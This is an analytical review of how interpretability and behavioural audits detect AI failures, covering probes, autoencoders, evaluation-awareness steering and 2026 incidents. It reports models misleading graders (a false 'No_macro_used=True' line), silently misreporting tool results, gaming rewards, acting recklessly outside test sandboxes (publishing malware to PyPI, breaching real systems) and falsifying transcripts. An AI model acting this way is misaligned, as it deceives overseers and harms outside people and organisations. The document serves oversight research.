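Denamganaï's probe found information that the text tools missed, and simple probes have outperformed a more elaborate tool before. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests in prompts that differed from the training data. They expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to rely less on accidental patterns in that data. They trained classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on others that included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards.

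A linear probe on the ordinary activations reached an AUC above 0.999 on the changed inputs. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data well. A classifier with about 20 features could fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the changed inputs. The researchers also trained linear probes on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt from its features. The AUC of these probes was 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the changed inputs, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

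The autoencoder was useful for finding faults in the data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers removed this difference and others before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoder too. Without that correction, a classifier might have done well in testing and failed on harmful questions. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods.

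Linear probes take a model's activations as input, so their success is evidence that the model's internals contain useful information. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so somebody must already know about the failure.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how models would behave on a new kind of input by examining them only on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, each string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested.

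Li and colleagues looked at the models' attention heads, components that give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. In some models, a head's weights on familiar strings showed where a parenthesis closed before its partner had opened. These models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other small models would turn complicated English sentences into questions.

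These patterns were not always part of how the models applied the rule. When the researchers forced the heads to weight every earlier symbol equally, many models with the most common type of pattern became better at applying the nesting rule to new strings. The pattern predicted that a model would use the rule even though it interfered with the rule's use, so an explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful to how the model works. Equalising the weights reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly related. An experiment that confirms a mechanism on ordinary inputs may therefore be a poor guide to unusual ones.

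The study shows that a model's internals can contain advance evidence of how it will generalise. But the researchers knew both candidate rules and had hundreds of models with known answers. Anyone who knew the two rules could also have run "())(" through a model and seen which rule it applied. Li and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and expect larger models to be harder to predict because individual attention heads matter less in them.

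### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer that revises a model can look for unexpected changes without labelling examples of any failure. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. In the simpler method, a language model reads both versions' responses to the same 1,000 real prompts, lists the differences and groups similar ones. The other method passes the responses through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one version's responses. Neither method reads the internals of the models being compared, so the study tests sparse autoencoders as a way to analyse text.

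The autoencoder method and the simpler method were about equally accurate on new prompts. Both detected that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often than the stable version. The researchers confirmed this by counting, and found tables in 13.9% of the preview version's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's. The simpler method described the change as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method identified the characters that form the tables. Both methods also detected harmful advice from a model that researchers had trained on risky financial tips. Only the simpler method identified that this model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

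Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly affected its responses to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied a natural language autoencoder to the differences in activations between models with a secret word and the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. But the secrets were planted, so the method may have benefited from the same anomalies as other tests of this kind.

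### Tools for suggesting hypotheses

Supporters of these tools can reply that a tool only has to suggest possible failures or causes for an auditor to check by other means, so prediction is the wrong test. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* similarly says that poor results for probes matter little to someone who wants sparse autoencoders only for discovering features.

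Karvonen and colleagues tested this reply on four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian because some prompts in its training data had been translated into English without their responses. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

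Four cases are not many, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could usually get close to the cause of a behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If the behaviour is common, testing 100 guesses with 30 responses each takes 3,000 runs. If it occurs once in 1,000 responses, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three, to be reasonably confident that one edit has reduced the rate. Testing 100 guesses would take about 300,000 runs, and a tool that put the right guess among the first three would reduce this to 9,000. But such a tool would have to distinguish good guesses from bad ones, and the three tools did not help with that even for common behaviours.

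A tool might still help an auditor first notice a failure. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test does not cover one real use, scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions.

A direct experiment would use unaltered models and give several teams of AI auditors the same total budget for each one. All the teams could run the model, but only some could spend part of their budget on an interpretability tool. Each team would have to reproduce every suspected failure on fresh prompts, and judges who did not know which tools the team had used would decide whether the failure was worth fixing. The main result would be the number of distinct, confirmed failures per dollar. False leads would lower a tool's score because checking them uses up the budget.

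Some teams should also receive tool output from unrelated conversations, as in Denamganaï's control, because any extra text might give an auditor ideas. The researchers could estimate what every team missed by auditing a model just before its release and later adding the failures that users reported. The best evidence for a tool would be that the teams using it had found more of these user-reported failures before release.

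## What has interpretability contributed to the release of real models?

Published accounts of real releases can show how researchers first noticed a problem, what analysing the model's internals added, how they checked the finding, and whether it changed the model, its tests or its release. They do not compare the audit with the same audit done without interpretability. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which audits its own models and chooses which findings to publish.

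### A model that recognised its tests

In 2025, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about a Google DeepMind team's work, Nanda (2025) explains that the model was much better than earlier ones at recognising when it was being tested. This result was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in use.

Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from its activations while it took the misalignment tests. In simplified form,

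$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{user}})$$

where $h$ is an activation during a test and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. According to Nanda, the altered model no longer seemed to think that it was being tested, so the researchers could use their misalignment tests again.

Here steering fixed a problem with the tests, that the model could recognise them, and it works on any test the developer already has. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, also makes tests harder to recognise, but it can't easily cover staged emergencies, because such situations rarely occur in real use.

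However, the results of such a test are hard to interpret. If the steered model misbehaves more, it may have stopped suspecting a test, or the steering may have damaged its judgement. Researchers can check for damage by steering the model equally strongly in random directions. If the model still behaves well when steered in the chosen direction, that direction may have captured only part of its awareness of being tested. Nanda gives no figure for how often the steered model misbehaved, so readers cannot tell from the account how much misbehaviour the original tests missed.

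In Nanda's view, interpretability researchers' long-standing work toward a near-complete understanding of networks contributed nothing in this case. The successful method was a subtraction based on one pair of prompts, which requires access to activations but very little understanding of how the model works.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. The problem was visible in the outputs, but its cause was unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

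In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. It seemed to give too much weight to slight and misleading hints about the user's native language. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found the half-translated examples mentioned earlier.

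The autoencoder suggested a cause, and the training data supported it. To confirm the cause, the researchers would have needed to correct the examples, retrain the model and see whether the switching stopped. The case study reports neither a correction nor any effect on the release. The autoencoder may also have been unnecessary, since older Claude models could often guess this cause in the test by Karvonen and colleagues.

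An automated behavioural audit found the other fault before release. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results without telling the user. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

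The transcript alone did not show whether the model had planned to mislead the user or had trusted its own arithmetic. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and returned to that answer later. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that moment and had not planned to deceive.

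They checked part of this explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. This supports the claim that the model relied on its own calculation, but is weaker evidence about its intentions. The difference matters because a developer might change the model's training much more extensively to address planned deception than to address a bad habit of relying on its own calculations.

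A black-box experiment could have tested the same explanation by giving the model a problem too hard to solve without the tool, so that it had no answer of its own to report instead. If the model then reported the tool's result, its earlier behaviour probably came from relying on its own calculation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for general themes, because the details are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. On ordinary text, claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. These patterns were found in claims that can be checked against the text, and they may not hold as well for claims about what the model was thinking, which nobody can check that way.

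### An unspoken plan to fool a grader

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, the researchers examined a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used a macro anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its script. The autoencoder's descriptions described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. The model's output did not mention a grader.

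A program could have caught this violation by searching the script for macros, and anyone who then read the false line would have been suspicious. The internal evidence suggests that the line was a deliberate attempt to deceive rather than a careless mistake, and that the model might try to mislead graders in other tasks, where the deception may be harder to spot.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. They asked the model for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with and without a scoring rule in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. Without the rule, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's descriptions showed that the model internally represented both the reward and a suspicion that the task was an alignment test.

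The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edits to steer the model at a single token of the prompt, as they had with the rhyming couplet. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the model's choice. But the experiment without the scoring rule had already shown that the rule caused the even answers. The steering result also came from a different model, on a prompt where that model's behaviour was unstable, so it does not confirm the interpretation of Mythos Preview's script.

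Anthropic also used internal features to look for unreported problems in transcripts. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests), describes an automated program that regularly sampled transcripts during training and looked for sparse autoencoder features associated with deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). This search is closer to discovery than investigating a fault that testers have already seen. To measure its value, researchers would need to compare it with a language model that reads the same transcripts at the same cost.

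### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

The natural language autoencoder also gave Anthropic a way to estimate how often a model recognises a test without saying so. One of the company's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

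To turn such observations into a rate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript counted as showing awareness of being tested if at least one description did. The judge had to exclude descriptions that only noted an exam-like format. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the judge's 97% of the time.

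The researchers applied this measure to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests of Opus 4.6. On 10 of the 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts showed unspoken awareness, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic (4%), both about designing evaluations. Rates on samples of customers' conversations were also low but above zero.

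The researchers treat 4% as a rough estimate of the background rate, but it comes from only 50 sessions and has a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%. A test with a rate slightly above 5% may therefore not differ from real use at all. Requiring only one positive description also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts:

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx0.049$$

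The measure can also miss awareness that appears only briefly. If 1% of the tokens show signs of it, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model wrote about being tested. The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling only 50 tokens from responses that were thousands of tokens long. That can't be the full explanation, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

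Since nobody can observe what a model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

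A tool that reacted only to exam-like wording would pass this check too, so the researchers also steered the model without changing the prompts. On all six tests they tried, steering towards evaluation awareness increased the measured rate and steering away from it reduced it. This shows that the descriptions respond to the direction the researchers chose to represent awareness, but it is harder to establish whether that direction matches the model's actual belief.

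These checks justify using the measure to compare tests, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. A rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. A tester could instead show the model a transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from a test, but the model might notice clues it had missed at the time or answer dishonestly. The researchers accept linear probes might also work. They planned to include the autoencoder measure in future audits before release, so the internal analysis changed Anthropic's testing.

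### Does the awareness change behaviour?

Later system cards reported more evidence of evaluation awareness. According to *Section 4a*, another outside summary, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. In November 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave a figure of 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic produced these later figures. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator's evidence connects the model's awareness to a specific choice it made.

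The 29% figure may count weaker signs, so the difference is not reliable evidence of a trend. cheema mainly criticises the card for giving little or no indication of how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that notes a test and carries on as before is much less worrying than one that refrains from blackmail only because it expects someone to check. The 43% figure does not distinguish between these cases, because either choice could be connected to the model's awareness.

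*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect more directly, with a black-box experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes this model as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

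These results are tentative, as peralice acknowledges. They come from one task, and few real tests are so openly identified as tests. Still, the experiment gave an estimate of the effect's size and direction without access to the model's internals. The 34% may be too low, because the model may already have suspected a test in some of the original runs. Combining this experiment with steering would show more than either method alone, because Anthropic could steer the model away from that suspicion, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and estimate the rate without it.

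Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low" for Mythos 5.2, despite the higher measured evaluation awareness. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation of its safety argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

### The failures that audits missed

In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems while taking cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents with Claude models, all in exercises where the task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

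In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic stated that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. However, it had reported in the model's June system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model knew these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests and internal analysis had therefore both pointed to a milder form of the problem, but neither had shown how severe it could be.

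Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a similar exercise. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs under the same conditions would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one such action. Anthropic's tests missed the problem because none of them both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and set a task with no permitted solution.

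Interpretability would have to reveal gaps like this one to support the claim that it improves the discovery of failures. A useful internal finding would have led auditors to test what Mythos 5 did when it could complete its task only by going outside the exercise. The general finding about reckless actions did not lead them to that test in time.

Some of the evidence was also in transcripts that nobody had examined. One of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant group of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other incidents of similar severity. These searches relied on the transcripts and did not require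 activations.

### Explaining the incidents afterwards

Anthropic initially attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, the company concluded in September that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

The clearest evidence came from behavioural experiments, which showed that the model could recognise signs of a real system but was much less likely to do so in the middle of its task. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

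The investigators also changed what the model had seen and reran it from earlier points in the transcript. In reruns from just before it committed to publishing the software, stronger evidence that the internet was real increased the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a message stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped using its original route to PyPI in every run, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of them.

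Reminders of the permitted scope worked best immediately before an action, stopping the model in 90% of reruns. When the model took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. This suggests that the model's earlier actions made it more likely to continue. Developers can use this finding when deciding where to place reminders or checks.

The internal analysis used natural language autoencoders and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It produced weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic said that in practice it trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It was less certain about the interpretability results and the reruns.

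This preference has a drawback here, because written reasoning and answers are reliable evidence only if the model reports its thoughts honestly. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. It also contradicted itself when questioned further. Internal evidence would be most valuable in such a case, but the evidence from the tools was too weak to establish what the model believed.

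The investigation also did not find a definite root cause in the training data, but Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to security as well as alignment, because properly isolated test environments would have kept the models from reaching outside systems.

The incidents led Anthropic to change its testing and risk assessment, and neither change depended on the weak evidence from activations. Anthropic added a test that imitates the misconfigured exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. In September, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very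 low" to "low".

One result supports monitoring a model's internals. Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had argued persuasively that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead in this way. But Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it normally ships with its models for these exercises, and those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

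### Investigations by other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own investigation of the incident in its tests. Its researchers recreated the exercise in simulation, examined Mythos 5's actions and reasoning, and questioned it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as serious evidence even if the model says that the test is a simulation.

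Outside testers often have less access than developers. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed whether it could automate AI research. METR relied on queries to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. This access may be enough to measure abilities, but it does not let outside testers check a developer's claims about evidence from the model's internals.

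In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed.

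When a model may have altered its own records, investigators have good reason to want evidence from its internals. But Henry notes that METR's report never mentions activations or interpretability, and that METR could not even query the main model involved. Analysing those internals after an incident requires the model's weights and enough accurate records to recreate what it processed. Black-box monitoring might have been enough to limit the damage. OpenAI said that its usual monitor of written reasoning, which was not running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

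The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability company.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards solving specific safety problems. It would judge its progress by measurable results on current models. Nanda said in his talk that the team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without learning whether they were useful. Practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes described earlier, then showed where the autoencoders fell short, but the team also found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses.

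Some of the team's new methods do not use model internals. Nanda mentions reading the training transcripts of Gemini 3, which contained many oddities. Nanda also anticipates investigations like those of 2026, giving the example of a model that plants a security flaw in important code. Before deciding how to respond, the developer would need convincing evidence of whether the model was confused or acted deliberately.

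A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate incidents. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

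Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to obtain, but that translating activations into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so the company uses them alongside other safeguards. Its audits have also added internal analysis to behavioural tests. None of the releases described here shows a developer running fewer tests because of interpretability findings.

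## Can a clean internal inspection justify fewer tests?

Suppose a company has built a customer-service chatbot that must never reveal one customer's data to another. The company plans 30,000 test conversations, enough to rule out leaks in more than about 1 conversation in 10,000. Researchers then inspect the model and report that it compares the account in each request with the logged-in user's account and refuses if they differ. The company wants to cancel most of the tests.

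The argument for cancelling the tests has four premises. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that the model actually makes this comparison. It must hold for the conversations customers will have, including long ones and ones in other languages. Checking it must cost less than the tests it would replace. And it must cover every way the model could leak data, such as by summarising a document that mentions two customers.

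### Is the explanation faithful?

Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, and explanations of language models can be just as misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders make false statements about the text a model is reading at a substantial rate. The rate stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a single true claim from a description damaged reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results varied so much that reconstruction is only a weak check on any one claim.

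*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) explains why training can leave false statements in place. If "the invoice is from March" and "the invoice is from May" lead to the same reconstruction, training does not favor the true one.

To see how often this happens, Dingeto took a publicly released autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time. The test measures

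$$\Delta r(c)=r(z)-r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z$ is the original description, $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ changed, and $r$ scores the reconstruction from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The original descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The score also survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it mainly reflects the general subject of the text.

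The 2% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on artificial stories, where the truth of every statement was known. The reconstruction did depend on some specific claims, but those claims were false. For example, a verbaliser might write "lamp" whenever a merchant is selling rope, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "lamp" back into the activation for rope. The pair would then score well even though the description was false. Private codes of this kind appeared in all five runs with standard training. They largely stopped working when Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor,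 while true statements still affected the reconstruction.

The rewording and translation checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could miss a code like "lamp", because translating it into French would preserve its false meaning. A separately trained reconstructor is therefore a better check.

Dingeto proposes training the model itself so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. On a language model with 160 million parameters, a probe then ranked true statements about those facts above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected the lies (0.95), while on the ordinary model it did no better than chance (0.51). The chatbot company could use this method to keep the account holder's identity readable, but it would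 have to choose that fact in advance, and the probe would not show whether the fact affects the model's refusals.

Showing that requires evidence about the mechanism, which descriptions of single activations cannot provide. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a small set of connections in the network that produces the behaviour. They run the model on one input, replace the value passing through a connection with its value from a slightly different input, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this over many inputs and keep the connections with the largest average effects.

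Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit found depends on the sample of inputs. They studied three simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in three models with up to about a billion parameters. For each task, they resampled the data 100 times with replacement and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

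The average overlap was 0.56, about what two circuits of 25 connections each would have if they shared 18. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80. That is roughly the minimum Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

Part of the variation is real, because a connection can matter for one input and not for another. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. The fast approximations that researchers use on larger models added more noise. The choice of settings also mattered, and for one task, changing the settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09. Circuits were also less stable in the two larger models than in GPT-2 Small.

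The overlap counts every connection equally, so the circuits might share a stable core and differ only in minor connections. But a company that cancels tests because it found nothing suspicious in a circuit needs to know whether another sample would have produced a circuit with something suspicious in it.

### What does it cost to check an explanation?

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to calculate how strongly an experiment supports a claim about a model's internals. The researcher first states which inputs $X$ and which interventions $I$ the claim is about. Each run then gets a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the model behaves as the explanation predicts and 0 if it doesn't. The claim is about the average score,

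$$\theta=\mathbb{E}[Y(X,I)]$$

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to estimate $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Keeping the error within five percentage points takes 738 runs, and keeping it within one point takes about 18,400. The formula is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Researchers often watch the results arrive and stop when the results look good, which makes an explanation seem better than it is.

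Asiaee therefore uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. The more efficient version can be pictured as a series of bets. For each possible value $m$ of the average, a gambler starts with \$1 and bets against $m$ before every run. After $n$ runs the gambler has

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet on run $t$. If $m$ is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20. The researcher can therefore rule out every value of $m$ against which the gambler has reached \$20. This takes few runs when the scores vary little.

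Asiaee applied the method to a known circuit in GPT-2 Small that helps the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts and copied in the circuit's activations from the normal prompts, which restored about 97% of the normal behaviour on average. Asiaee needed 102 runs to confirm that the circuit restored at least 90%, and 357 to confirm at least 95%. With the simpler formula, adapted for repeated checking, the 90% claim took 1,875 runs.

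Checking one claim to this standard takes little effort, but the chatbot company needs a much higher standard. An explanation that holds in 95% of conversations could fail in one in 20, and the company wants to rule out a leak rate above 1 in 10,000. If it checks the explanation by sampling, it has to show that the explanation fails no more often than that. By the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, as many as the number of tests it hoped to cancel. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with multi-version software.

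The company could still run fewer tests if it used the same verified explanation for many requirements, or if it could check the explanation without sampling, as people can with a simple scorecard. Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions they expect to fail and correct for that choice afterwards. In one experiment, this approach roughly doubled the number of runs needed to confirm a good explanation, from 64 to 131, but it was more useful for finding failures.

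Testing an explanation takes many more runs when it has many parts. Suppose researchers want to measure the effects of 1,000 components to within five points, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are right. With the standard formula and a simple correction for making many claims, each component needs about 2,100 runs, or 2.1 million in total. Using natural language autoencoders to describe every activation in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for much longer transcripts.

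The result also applies only to the inputs and interventions the researcher specified. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified version that had half as many units in one layer. In both versions, Asiaee swapped some of the units' activations between two images. The two versions gave the same answer 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

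Likewise, an explanation that researchers have checked on short English conversations may fail on long Spanish ones. The company can check it on a sample of real conversations, but it could also directly search the answers in those conversations for leaks.

### Can an inspection show that a fault is absent?

Even if the chatbot compares accounts as the researchers say, it may leak data in some other way. The company needs evidence that no other way exists before it can justify canceling the tests.

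In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that interpretability cannot provide this kind of evidence with high confidence. Nanda used to accept the argument that developers must rely on interpretability to know whether a model is safe, because a deceptive model can give testers whatever answers they want but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda now objects that this argument holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

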